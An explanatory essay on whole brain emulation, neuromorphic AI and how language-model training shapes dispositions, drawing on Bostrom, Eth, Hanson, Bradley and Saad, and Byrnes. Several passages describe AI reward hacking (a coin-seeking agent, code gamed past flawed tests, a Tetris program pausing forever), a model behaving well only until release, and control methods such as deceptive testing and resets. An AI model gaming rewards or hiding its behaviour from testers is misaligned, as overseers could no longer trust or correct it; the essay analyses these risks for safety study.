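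A complete map can already support a surprisingly good model. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who is also an author of the emulation report, and his colleagues built one from an earlier map of a female fly's brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They set the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* as

strength = W × s × A

where A is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, s is +1 if neuron *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is a single number for the whole brain. They adjusted W until activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a neuron that extends the mouthparts at about 80% of its maximum rate. They adjusted nothing else. The model then agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, most of them about feeding and grooming.

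That is strong evidence that wiring alone explains much of what these circuits do. But every neuron in the model had the same electrical properties and stayed silent until stimulated, and the model left out most of the chemical signals that change a brain's state. The 91% figure also describes what the circuits do in flies generally. An upload would have to behave like the individual it was copied from, and nobody tested whether the model behaved like the one fly that the map came from.

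Lifelike movement is much weaker evidence. In March 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of a virtual fly moving around, although its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the project as a work in progress. Two weeks later, The Transmitter reported, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained it to move the body. A worm has no legs or wings, so the skill must have come from the training. Mineault found something similar in a popular demonstration of a fly brain playing a video game. The demonstration's maker said that it had learned one piece of music and couldn't play others.

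### Whether people would understand emulations better

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examines three advantages that emulation might have over AI built from scratch, and he doubts all of them to some extent. One, according to *Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's guide to this part of the chapter, is that people better understand how emulations would perform. A firm that emulated an accountant would know roughly what to expect, including what she found boring and which mistakes she tended to make. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* adds that the technology should be easier to foresee, because researchers would almost certainly emulate a worm before a person.

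Emulating the worm C. elegans may not give useful warning of when human brain emulation will arrive. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, and forty years later they still have no full emulation of it. When they succeed, people will know that the method works, but not how long it will take to get from 300 neurons to 86 billion. If AI does most of the work by then, it might not take long.

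Bostrom replies that people would know much less about how a modified emulation would behave. You can predict that a friend will be late because you have seen her be late before, even if you don't know how her brain produces that behaviour. But you couldn't predict from that experience what she would be like with a larger cortex or no need for sleep. The makers of an emulation could copy a brain without a theory of thinking, but they would need one to predict the effects of their changes.

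He also points out that engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand, but companies did not design the leading models of 2026 that way. An unmodified emulation would probably be easier to understand than those models, at least for predicting its behaviour in ordinary situations.

### Human motives and how a copy might lose them

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes human-based AI, which consists of extended humans and emulations of humans, from all other AI. Chalmers expected human-based systems to share the basic values of the people they came from, and thought the risks might be smaller in a world of familiar beings. These systems would also inherit human faults, but people understand those faults fairly well. A model trained on a person's diary is not human-based in this sense, even if it sounds like that person.

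Chalmers did not expect emulations to agree with their originals about everything. An emulation that shared the ordinary human wish to survive might care more about emulations' rights than a biological person does. He thought making several copies of one person, or adjusting a copy after starting it, would increase such differences.

Bostrom doubts the copying itself, because a copy might do useful work without keeping the person's character. The fly maps give some idea of how this could happen. Male and female flies have largely the same neurons for sensing and moving. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are absent from the female brain or differ from their female counterparts, and these neurons are concentrated in regions involved in making decisions. They help males and females respond differently to the same sights and smells.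 A copied brain could therefore have most neurons right, see and move normally, and still want different things from the original.

The comparison is limited because evolution shaped the differences between the sexes, while copying errors would be more or less random. But individuals also differ in ways a general model would miss. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that genetically identical flies have habits, such as a preference for turning left, that last for days. A model with the same settings for every neuron has little chance of capturing such habits, and a person's sense of loyalty may depend on even finer details.

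These errors would also be hard to find. An employer could check in an afternoon whether an emulated accountant still adds up correctly, but it would be much harder to check whether the copy would refuse a large bribe, because the original was rarely, if ever, offered one. Her family might notice something wrong when they talked to the copy, but they would mostly be judging its memory and manner. Buyers would pay for useful work, so developers might stop improving the copy once it could do the job, before anyone knew whether its character had survived.

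Even a perfect copy of a human brain would have only human motives. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's view that humans are often not very nice and that human nature may not be a good template. One reader suggests elephants instead, since they don't hunt or wage war, but another replies that elephants kill hundreds of people a year. Developers could choose unusually decent volunteers to copy, but 80,000 Hours says human motives might not last in a strange digital environment.

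### Testing the promise on one kind person

Suppose a company scans the brain of a nurse whose colleagues have known her for thirty years as kind and honest. It makes a thousand copies, runs them a thousand times faster than a biological brain and edits them to be more productive. It tells the public that each copy will act as the nurse would.

If the scan is perfect, the first copy wakes up with the nurse's character but in a situation she has never faced, because a company now owns the computer she runs on. Her colleagues could predict very well how she would comfort a frightened patient, but they would have little idea how she would treat an employer that could switch her off. At this point, the company's prediction is still reasonable for situations like those in her old life.

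Making more copies changes what the group might do, even though it doesn't change any individual copy. Suppose one person in a hundred would fall for a particular dishonest argument. Among a thousand different people, about ten would fall for it and the others could stop them. A thousand fresh copies of the nurse hearing it in identical circumstances would probably react alike. If they did, and the nurse had a 1% chance of falling for it, there would be a 1% chance that all the copies fell for it and a 99% chance that none did. The average number fooled would still be ten, but if all the copies were fooled, none would be left to object. The copies would become less alike as they had different experiences, which would reduce this danger but also make each copy less like the nurse.

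At a thousand times normal speed, the copies would live through nearly three years for each day in the outside world. Waiting an hour for a supervisor's answer would feel like six weeks. The nurse's colleagues have known her for thirty years, and the copies would live through that much time in eleven days. After five weeks they would have lived for almost a century since the scan, and nobody has any experience of how a person's character develops over that long. The company could keep the copies predictable by repeatedly resetting them to the day of the scan, but they would forget everything they had learned since then.

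The prediction clearly fails once engineers edit the copies, because the edits are meant to make them act differently from the nurse. The engineers might find that copies finish more work once they stop worrying about colleagues in trouble. They would then have made the copies less kind without intending to, because they measured only output. They could also measure kindness and reject any edit that reduced it, but then they would be relying on their own ability to specify and test good motives, as people who build AI from scratch must.

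### A slower takeoff and a world of competitors

The remaining advantage of emulation is that it might lead to a slower takeoff, in which machine intelligence takes longer to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Emulations would at first be faster and more numerous than people, but not much better thinkers. They might also be inefficient programs, which would limit how many copies anyone could run.

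The hardware figures give this some support. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of one mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, and a leading AI chip of 2025 had 288 gigabytes. If human neurons needed the same amount, one human emulation would fill the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips. A thousand copies of the nurse would then need millions of chips, even at normal speed. Needing that many chips would slow things down greatly if emulation arrived soon. If it arrived decades later, when chips were much cheaper, a company might be able to run a million copies in the first week.

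*Superintelligence 27* also gives a reason to expect sudden progress. An emulation that lacks some essential part may be useless until researchers add that part, and then become a working mind. In that case governments would not have a long series of slightly better emulations to learn from, although emulated animals would give some warning.

Bostrom thinks a slower takeoff might make control easier because people would have more time to respond. But rivals would also have more time to catch up, so the world would be more likely to end up with many competing powers, which he considers a serious disadvantage. Overall, he thinks emulation probably makes the first transition less risky, but he finds the balance unclear once he adds the danger of a second transition to other machine intelligence.

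In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes what many competing owners of emulations might do. An employer who needs another good lawyer can copy an existing one, so wages fall until they barely pay for the hardware. Employers keep copying whoever is most productive, and Hanson expects most emulations to descend from fewer than a thousand people. Many copies exist only to finish a short task. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too hard to understand for anyone to make more than small adjustments to them, so most change in his world comes from choosing whom to copy.

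The population's values can therefore change even if every copy is perfect. Suppose the nurse and a more ruthless colleague start with equal numbers of copies, but the colleague is slightly more profitable and her numbers grow 5% faster in each round of copying. After 100 rounds, the colleague would have about 130 copies for each copy of the nurse. Each copy would act just as its original would, so the forecast about individuals would be correct, but the kind nurse's copies would make up less than 1% of the population. Competition wouldn't necessarily favour ruthlessness, since customers also pay for honesty and teams work better when their members trust one another, but it would favour kindness only as far as kindness was profitable.

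We can roughly predict wages in Hanson's world from ordinary economics if emulations compete for work and are cheap to copy. Changing the outcome would be much harder for any single company or country, because those that refused to copy the most profitable workers would lose business to those that did. Governments could limit copying or set a minimum wage for emulations, but Hanson's scenario assumes they mostly won't. It also assumes that emulation arrives before AI that could do the same work more cheaply, which looks much less likely in 2026 than when he wrote.

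### When the system to control may be a person

Control measures that are mostly a technical matter for ordinary software might wrong an emulation. Bradley and Saad (2025) make this case in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* with a story about Emma, an emulation that a company develops in the 2080s. The company starts from the average of thousands of volunteers' brain scans, so Emma has no single original whose character she could inherit. It then adjusts her by trial and error for millions of subjective years until she can think coherently.

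They then try to make her safe. They let her believe that she has escaped, and if she uses her freedom badly, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again. Whenever she has unwanted thoughts, they cause her fear and stress, until the thoughts stop. They return her to whatever state makes her most productive. For paperwork, that is just after a nap at the end of a pleasant holiday. When a research problem has many parts, they make short-lived copies of her to solve each part.

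Bradley and Saad argue that the company plausibly wrongs Emma in ten ways. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. They argue that the usual methods of making an AI safe could easily involve these wrongs. The company deceives Emma, for example, because if she knew when she was being tested, she could behave well until her release and then do as she liked. Bradley and Saad don't claim that every emulation would suffer all ten wrongs, or that nobody could ever align one ethically.

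A company that copied one good person would need less of this treatment, because it wouldn't have to create a character from an average. But it would still want to test the copy, and Bradley and Saad object to the resets that would keep the nurse predictable. People can rely more on what they know about human motives when an emulation closely resembles a human being, but that resemblance also makes it harder to justify treating the emulation as equipment.

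The company might answer that Emma's life is good overall, perhaps because the company gives her a great deal of pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: helping a colleague get a large pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. The company's answer is even weaker when Emma has been copied, because a pleasant life for one copy does nothing for another whom the company has deleted.

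Another answer is that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations even worse if it got there first. This could be true, but Bradley and Saad observe that if every company reasons this way, they create the race they all use as an excuse. This gives companies a reason to seek a common rule, though a company that can't get its rivals to agree still faces a hard choice.

Perhaps the developers could make Emma want to serve. She might then consent to everything, but her consent would be a product of the treatment it was supposed to justify. The nurse's copies seem to be in a somewhat better position, because they would remember volunteering. But the nurse agreed before she knew what it was like to be an emulation, and a copy might change its mind on the first day. If the company then erased that day and started again, it could always find a copy that still agreed.

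All this matters only if emulations have interests of their own, and some philosophers think consciousness requires a living body. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that an emulation like Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They consider anything below 1% unreasonable for the chance that her interests matter as much as a human's, and they argue that even 1% would require a justification. In their story, the last stage of testing alone takes about 10 billion subjective years, so a 1% chance means an expected 100 million years of morally significant experience. Readers who distrust this calculation can still accept Bradley and Saad's simpler comparison with an airline, which nobody would allow to take a 1% risk of seriously harming its passengers.

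Treating emulations well would reduce the control that other people have over them. An emulation with a right to privacy could make plans in secret, and one with a right not to be edited could keep a dangerous goal. If emulations could vote, one resident of a town with 10,000 voters could gain a majority within a day by paying for 10,001 copies of herself. The town could refuse to let copies vote, but it would then be denying the vote to people who remember voting there all their adult lives.

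## How pursuing one route can bring another first

Someone who thinks emulations would be the safest machine minds to have first might still oppose research on them. An emulation project could produce something more dangerous before it succeeds, or it could succeed and leave people facing a harder step. Bostrom raised both possibilities in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*.

### Why brain research may yield neuromorphic AI

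Spillover is progress toward one technology that also brings another closer. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon names three main inputs to emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging, and the computational neuroscience needed to interpret the images. All three also speed up brain-like AI.

Neuromorphic AI needs much less neuroscience research than emulation does. If neuroscientists discovered the rule by which the cortex strengthens its connections when it learns, an AI company could try it in an artificial network within weeks, while an emulation project would still have most of its work to do. Bostrom therefore thought in 2014 that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a person.

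He also considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three kinds of machine intelligence. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) explains why. Neuromorphic AI would be messier than AI built from scratch, so its makers would find it harder to give it the values they wanted, and it would not inherit human values as an emulation might.

Investors are already paying for research of this kind. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, describes a company that wants to build AI inspired by the brain. It plans a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, groups of neurons that researchers believe play a key role in processing information. Flourish hopes to cut AI's power use by more than a factor of ten and reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.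 People who want to emulate brains also use electron microscopes, but Flourish doesn't need to copy a person's brain and can stop as soon as it finds a principle that works in software.

Some supporters of emulation welcome spillover. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press article released with the 2025 report on brain emulation, treats emulations partly as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". It also suggests trying some mental health experiments on a model first, a use that carries much less risk.

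### The second transition

Even if emulation came first, it probably wouldn't be the last step. The structure of the human brain limits how far anyone can improve an emulation. AI built from scratch has no such limit, and Bostrom expected it to become more powerful than emulations eventually. People would then face two dangerous transitions, the arrival of emulation and the later arrival of advanced AI in a world that already has enhanced or emulated minds, instead of the one they would face if AI came first.

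Salamon likewise calls emulation "not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so a world of emulations ends in either AGI or a lasting halt to research.

Bostrom accepts that the second transition, to AI, would be easier with emulations than with ordinary people alone. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he expects it to be less explosive, because the new AI would arrive among minds that were already fast and numerous. An AI is also probably easier to control when its controllers are closer to it in ability. And the group that developed emulation first might extend its lead far enough to build AI without rivals close behind. He is unsure whether these advantages would make up for going through two transitions.

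### Eth's reply

Eth thinks they probably would. He draws a graph of expected safety against likeness to the human brain. As a design becomes more like a brain, it gets messier and harder to align with chosen values, which lowers its safety. But a design that is very close to a particular brain brings human values with it, which raises its safety steeply. Together the two effects produce a J-shaped curve, with AI built from scratch at a moderate height on the left, neuromorphic AI at the bottom, and emulation at the top right. A simulation of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation.

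The curve reflects Eth's judgement rather than data. Its left end also looks less plausible in 2026 than it did in 2017, because Eth assumed that AI built from scratch would be fairly tidy, and today's leading models are not. If they are nearly as messy as a brain, neuromorphic AI may be only a little more dangerous than what companies are already building.

Eth agrees with Bostrom that the move from emulations to stronger AI would be riskier than the arrival of emulations, so he judges emulation mainly by how it would affect that move. If people chose able and ethical volunteers to copy, the copies would be good candidates for building AI safely. Eth expects public debate to favour such volunteers, because more people would want to upload someone better than themselves than would want to upload someone worse. Emulations could also help an AI learn human values from feedback, since emulations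 running a thousand times faster than biological people could give a thousand times as much feedback in a month.

Salamon also argues that a lead in developing emulations could allow much more time for safety work. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project had a similar lead and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, the emulations would have about four thousand subjective years to work on safety before a rival caught up.

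How much they could do with that time depends on the work. A training run that takes three months would feel like 250 years to these researchers, so they would have plenty of time for theory but couldn't run many more experiments than anyone else. The benefit is also much smaller at lower speeds. At five times human speed, a four-year lead would feel like only twenty years.

Eth draws on Hanson's *The Age of Em* to describe the character of emulated workers. Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and finds weaker evidence that they would coordinate better. But Eth concedes that intense competition in the economy Hanson describes might lead firms to race to build AI and go without safeguards.

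His fallback argument is that if a team of such emulations couldn't build safe AI, ordinary people would be even less likely to do so. That seems right if both groups work under the same conditions. But emulations might attempt it sooner and under more pressure, and ordinary people might use the extra years to agree on a slower pace.

Many people who followed the subject once thought emulation was the safer route to superintelligence. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants held this view. The workshop took place at the Singularity Summit, so the participants were not a random sample of experts.

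### Tools that favour emulation

Eth supports speeding up emulation only in ways that raise the chance that it comes first, lower the chance that AI built from scratch does, and do not raise the chance that neuromorphic AI does. General funding for neuroscience could fail this test, because researchers might learn how the brain works long before anyone could copy one.

Eth proposes nanoscale neural probes instead, which would record activity inside and between the cells of a living brain. An electron microscope can show the structure of a dead brain but not its activity. MRI works on living people but is far too coarse, and existing methods for recording single cells can't follow large circuits. Eth argues that much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells, so an emulation probably needs data that only such probes could supply. Neuromorphic AI could often do without them,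 because engineers can invent substitutes for mechanisms they don't understand.

One objection is that better probes would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with AI built from scratch. Eth replies that emulation and neuromorphic AI would probably arrive at close to the same time, while AI built from scratch may arrive much earlier or much later than both. Suppose better probes would bring neuromorphic AI forward by five years and emulation by ten. The table gives two invented cases, with arrival times in years from now.

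| Case | Technology | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain research ahead | Neuromorphic AI | 30 | 25 |
| | Emulation | 32 | 22 |
| | AI from scratch | 50 | 50 |
| AI from scratch ahead | Neuromorphic AI | 30 | 25 |
| | Emulation | 32 | 22 |
| | AI from scratch | 10 | 10 |

When brain research is ahead, probes cause emulation to come first instead of neuromorphic AI. When AI built from scratch is ahead, probes don't change which technology comes first. Overall, then, they make neuromorphic AI less likely to come first. But if emulation would take 45 years without probes, it would still take 35 with them, and neuromorphic AI would arrive ten years before it.

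It is also uncertain whether emulation needs these probes. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that automated scanning of dead brains, combined with laboratory experiments on neurons, could be enough. Eth was very doubtful. The fly model described earlier gives some support to both views, because it predicted most results for feeding and grooming from wiring alone, but its connections were fixed, so it couldn't learn. If probes are needed to see how living brains learn, they might also reveal the principle that neuromorphic AI lacks.

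### The danger of half-finished emulations

Some critics think that emulation research is harmful by default, whichever tools it uses, because of what researchers would have to produce on the way to a finished emulation. They think the finished emulation itself might be worth its risks.

Some features of the brain, such as the ways connections change over hours and days, are much harder to model than others, so a project would probably spend years with some parts working and others missing. If it neared a capable human mind, the working parts would include some that make human minds capable. AI companies have the chips and engineers to use those parts immediately, without waiting for the ones that make a person kind. A project that stalls halfway would therefore leave the world at the lowest point of Eth's J-shaped curve.

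Machine learning could make this worse. Researchers who can't measure some mechanism may train a network to stand in for it, keeping whatever makes the whole model work well, which isn't necessarily what the original brain did. The model might match a person for thirty seconds but become steadily less human over a week. A Stanford project seeks to train a digital twin of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), though questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful.

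A single secret project could in theory achieve emulation without releasing anything. It would need a large staff, many specialised machines and probably decades, and it would have to prevent leaks the whole time. Even if it published nothing, people who left would know which methods had worked.

Defenders of emulation research reply that a careful project would start with animals. Researchers could check an emulated mouse against real mice and correct their methods, with no risk of the emulation taking over the world. But the work could still help someone build a different kind of AI first. If a mouse's cortex learns in much the same way as a human's, the mouse project could reveal a learning principle that AI developers can use.

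A better reply is that different kinds of brain research reveal different things. People might learn a good deal about motives from a wiring map of the regions that produce fear, hunger or affection, but little about how the cortex learns. Some researchers who worry about brain-like AI support brain mapping for this reason. Critics answer that a project to emulate a whole brain has to map the cortex as well.

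History doesn't settle the dispute. The critics agree that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, which they attribute to neuroscience's limited progress. That may be true, but it means their prediction will be hard to test until the research is much more advanced.

### A worked comparison of risks

Invented numbers can show how these disagreements affect the decision. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.30 if AI built from scratch comes first and 0.50 if neuromorphic AI does. If emulation comes first, its arrival carries a risk of 0.05, and the second transition carries a risk of 0.15 for a world that survives the arrival. Let q be the probability that pursuing emulation yields neuromorphic AI first. The total risk of pursuing emulation is then

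risk = 0.50q + (1 − q)(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15)

The 0.95 is there because people face the second transition only if they survive the first. The last bracket comes to about 0.19, so emulation would be much safer than AI built from scratch if people could be sure of getting it. The total risk is 0.25 when q is 0.2, still below the 0.30 for AI built from scratch, but it rises to 0.32 when q is 0.4. The two routes are equally risky when q is about 0.35.

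The break-even point moves a long way if the risk of the second transition changes:

| Risk of the second transition | Total risk if q = 0 | Total risk if q = 0.2 | Total risk if q = 0.4 | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 | None |

In the bottom row, emulated researchers handle AI no better than ordinary people do. Pursuing emulation then adds risk even without spillover, because people face the same dangerous step plus an extra one before it. Emulation is worthwhile only if its arrival reduces the later risk from 0.30 to below about 0.26.

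Neither Bostrom nor Eth gives numbers like these. They agree that neuromorphic AI is the worst of the three to get first, and that the arrival of emulations would probably be less dangerous than that of AI built from scratch. They disagree about how much emulations would reduce the risk of the second transition, and whether people can keep q low by choosing the right tools. Bostrom doubts that the gains outweigh the added dangers, while Eth is fairly hopeful on both questions.

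The 0.50 is also questionable, even though they agree on the ranking. If modern AI is already almost as messy as neuromorphic AI would be, the figure might be 0.35. Pursuing emulation would then reduce the risk for any q below about 0.68, with the other original numbers unchanged.

The calculation also assumes that neuromorphic AI can't come first unless people pursue emulation. Companies such as Flourish make that doubtful. If neuromorphic AI had a 0.2 chance of coming first anyway, and AI built from scratch came first otherwise, the risk of leaving emulation alone would be 0.34 instead of 0.30. The comparison therefore depends on how much the emulation project changes the odds, which Salamon said was the part she was most uncertain about. Eth's condition is stricter than the calculation requires, since he would reject any project that raised the chance of neuromorphic AI, even if it lowered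 the total risk.

The formula counts only catastrophes, so it gives no weight to the suffering of emulations, or to people alive today who might die before advanced technology could save them. It also treats the risks as fixed, although a rushed emulation project might raise several of them at once.

### Whether the same reasoning applies to enhancing people

Enhanced people would probably go on to build superintelligent machines, so they would also face a second transition. The danger of spillover is much smaller for genetic enhancement. Embryo selection relies on statistical links between DNA and test scores, and researchers can find thousands of these without learning how the brain thinks. They would learn even less about how the brain works from reforming institutions.

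Brain–computer interfaces are closer to emulation in this respect, because their makers have to record from neurons and interpret the signals, and what they learn could help neuromorphic AI. Eth counts better interfaces among the benefits of his probes, since the same devices might enhance people and so reduce their mistakes in aligning AI. Whether that benefit outweighs the help to neuromorphic AI depends on how much an implant can improve a healthy person's thinking. Bostrom's doubts about this also apply to implants made with probes.

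The main side effect of genetic enhancement is the general speed-up of AI research discussed earlier. If enhancement carries a 0.01 risk of its own and lowers the later risk from AI from 0.30 to 0.25, the total risk is about 0.26. But if it mostly helps people build AI sooner, with less preparation, and raises the later risk to 0.32, the total is about 0.33. The calculation is similar to the one for emulation, but the dispute is over what enhanced people would choose to work on.

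### What AI's lead changes

Superintelligence 27 explains that Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. A modest push might then change which comes first. In 2026, their arrival times don't look close. Saad (2025) describes progress toward detailed emulations of the human brain as modest compared with progress in AI, and thinks such emulations may not be feasible for decades.

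This greatly reduces what a push for emulation could achieve. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI built from scratch comes first whatever the emulation project does. If the original numbers apply in the remaining 10% of cases, with q at 0.2, the total risk falls from 0.30 to about 0.295. But if the project's discoveries also raised the risk from AI built from scratch from 0.30 to 0.31, the total would be about 0.304, and the project would have increased the risk overall.

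By contrast, the Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* reports that shorter AGI timelines led some people to ask whether a large effort could speed up emulation or brain interfaces enough for either to arrive before AGI. Faster AI progress makes a safer alternative more urgent but leaves less time to build one, so the case for such an effort depends on how much it could speed up the work.

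AI's lead increases the danger of spillover in one way and reduces it in another. AI companies now have enough computing power and money to use a helpful discovery about the brain very quickly. But AI is also advancing fast without such discoveries, and many of them would add little. A model that imitated a person for thirty seconds, for example, wouldn't do much that language models can't already do. A method for learning continuously from experience, as people do, might add a great deal, and Flourish reportedly plans to put a model that can learn this way on consumer devices.

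Progress in AI can also lead to emulation. Salamon considers a sequence in which a partly controlled AGI develops emulation, and the emulations then design more advanced AI. Even with excellent AI help, scanning a brain, testing the method on animals and checking how the emulations behave over time might well take a year or more. The plan works only if nobody builds a much stronger AI in the meantime.

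## Building machine intelligence from scratch

AI built from scratch is far ahead of the other routes to superintelligence, so its dispositions are the ones people most urgently need to foresee. In 2014 there was reason to hope this would be fairly easy because, as Bostrom pointed out, engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. For example, they might keep its goals in one readable file, separate from its knowledge of the world, so that anyone could open the file to find out what the AI was trying to do.

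The companies behind today's leading models instead choose the structure of a neural network, the data and a way of scoring results, and a training process then sets billions of numbers inside the network. Training also produces the model's goals and other dispositions. No file lists them, so developers learn what they are largely by watching what the model does.

### How training produces dispositions

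Training begins with a network whose parameters are random. In the first stage, pretraining, developers give it an enormous amount of human writing, and it has to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is

penalty = −log₂ p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the text says that the capital of France is Paris. If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 1/8, the penalty is 3 bits. If it gave 1/2, the penalty is 1 bit. The training program changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and then moves on to more text.

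The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, gives the example in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) of asking a base model for the largest island in Indonesia. The model might reply with more trivia questions, because the text looks like part of a quiz. Developers therefore train it further on sample answers of the kind they want. In this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model is still learning to imitate text, but text that people have chosen or written for the purpose.

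Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people or other AI systems judge which is best. Developers train a second network to predict those judgements and use its scores as a reward. They then adjust the model to increase

average reward − β × KL

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from what they were before this stage, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. The second term matters because the scoring network is imperfect. If developers push too hard for high scores, the model can end up printing the word "bean" over and over.

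The last stage, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, uses tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. It can learn useful habits this way, such as dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another, without anyone demonstrating them.

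Rewarding a model for results doesn't determine why it produces them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. Both behaviors earned full reward during training, so nobody could tell from the reward which one the agent had learned. Similarly, a coding model can learn either to write correct programs or to get programs past the tests, and if the tests are flawed, a program can pass without being correct. Exploiting such a flaw to get the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking.

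### Why imitation might make models benign

Byrnes thinks the mix of these stages explains why language models have been fairly benign so far, and why later AI may not be. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he points out that nothing accomplishes a difficult task by acting at random, so a capable AI must have some way to find the right actions. He argues that only two ways work in practice. The AI can imitate people who already know what to do, or it can search for actions that lead to a result it wants, which he calls consequentialism.

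Pretraining makes a language model imitate people unusually directly, because the model predicts what a person would write next and then writes it. People can't imitate this way, because hearing a friend speak is different from moving one's own tongue, and they copy others only when they want to. You may try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but be put off if it's someone you despise. A base model reproduces human behaviour without any such choice, along with the habits and desires that underlie it. When a person is kind to you, it is usually not the first step of a plot, and Byrnes thinks people can make roughly the same inference about the language models of 2025.

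He expects the inference to fail for an AI that learns mainly from reward. Suppose such an AI, with no social instincts, watches a man called Ahmed queue for an ice cream and get one. It learns that queueing leads to ice cream, so it will queue if it wants ice cream. But it doesn't learn to want to wait its turn for the sake of fairness, or to care whether Ahmed gets his. It could understand Ahmed's wishes, as a hunter understands an animal's, and still treat him only as something to exploit. Even a kind objective can go wrong in such an AI. If it wants above all to make a person happy, it might drug them.

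Byrnes told Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that people who built AI in the 2010s commonly saw this happen. Their systems learned from reward or searched for plans, and they exploited any loophole that raised the score. One program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. He thinks this is why people who worked on AI safety were more pessimistic before language models arrived.

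People are the obvious counterexample, because they learn from reward and make plans but mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which make kindness and fitting in rewarding in themselves. He guesses that the relevant part of the brain's reward system would fill dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are, and he is researching that question. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky on one point, because programmers will be able to write an AI's reward function directly, whereas ours evolved through trial and error. In his view, a reward-driven AI will predictably be ruthless by default, and it will be controllable only if somebody works out the right reward in time. When Liron asked for his probability of doom, he reluctantly said 90%.

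Byrnes applies the same reasoning to language models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a base model's behaviour is decent and would stay decent under temptation, 5% is decent only until there is something to gain by behaving otherwise, and 35% is rude or incoherent. Feedback training removes most of the last kind, but the judges can't tell the other two apart, so both grow in proportion, to about 92% and 8%. Training on checkable tasks then favours whatever succeeds, which Byrnes expects to increase the untrustworthy share. He describes an exchange rate at which developers give up some trustworthiness for competence. Better tasks and closer checking could improve the rate, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate the loss of trustworthiness.

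### How much comes from pretraining

To show how heavily language models rely on imitation, Byrnes offers some partly made-up figures for the chance that a model gives a correct answer when someone asks for a difficult proof. The number of bits that a stage contributes is

bits = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before)

so each doubling of the chance counts as one bit.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added | Share of all bits |
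|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – | – |
| Pretraining on human text | 0.1% | 156 | 95% |
| Feedback training | 1% | 3 | 2% |
| Training on checkable tasks | 30% | 5 | 3% |

Byrnes says that imitation is 99% of the explanation. His own figures give about 95%, but the difference hardly affects his point. He also thinks feedback training tends to make models a little less clever, so the tenfold gain in the third row may come from models being more likely to attempt the proof when asked.

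He gives a second estimate in the interview with Liron. One paper found that when a model trained on checkable tasks gets an answer on the first try, the model it started from can usually find it within a thousand tries. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so the extra training supplied about ten bits, compared with the hundreds or thousands he attributes to pretraining. He is unsure how much to trust such papers, because researchers outside the AI companies may not know the best methods.

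There is also a reason to expect a large gap. Pretraining on a thousand-token proof corrects the network a thousand times, each time with the correct token. In reinforcement learning, a verdict of "right" or "wrong" at the end of a long attempt provides at most one bit of information. A company could therefore use as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and the reinforcement learning would change the network much less.

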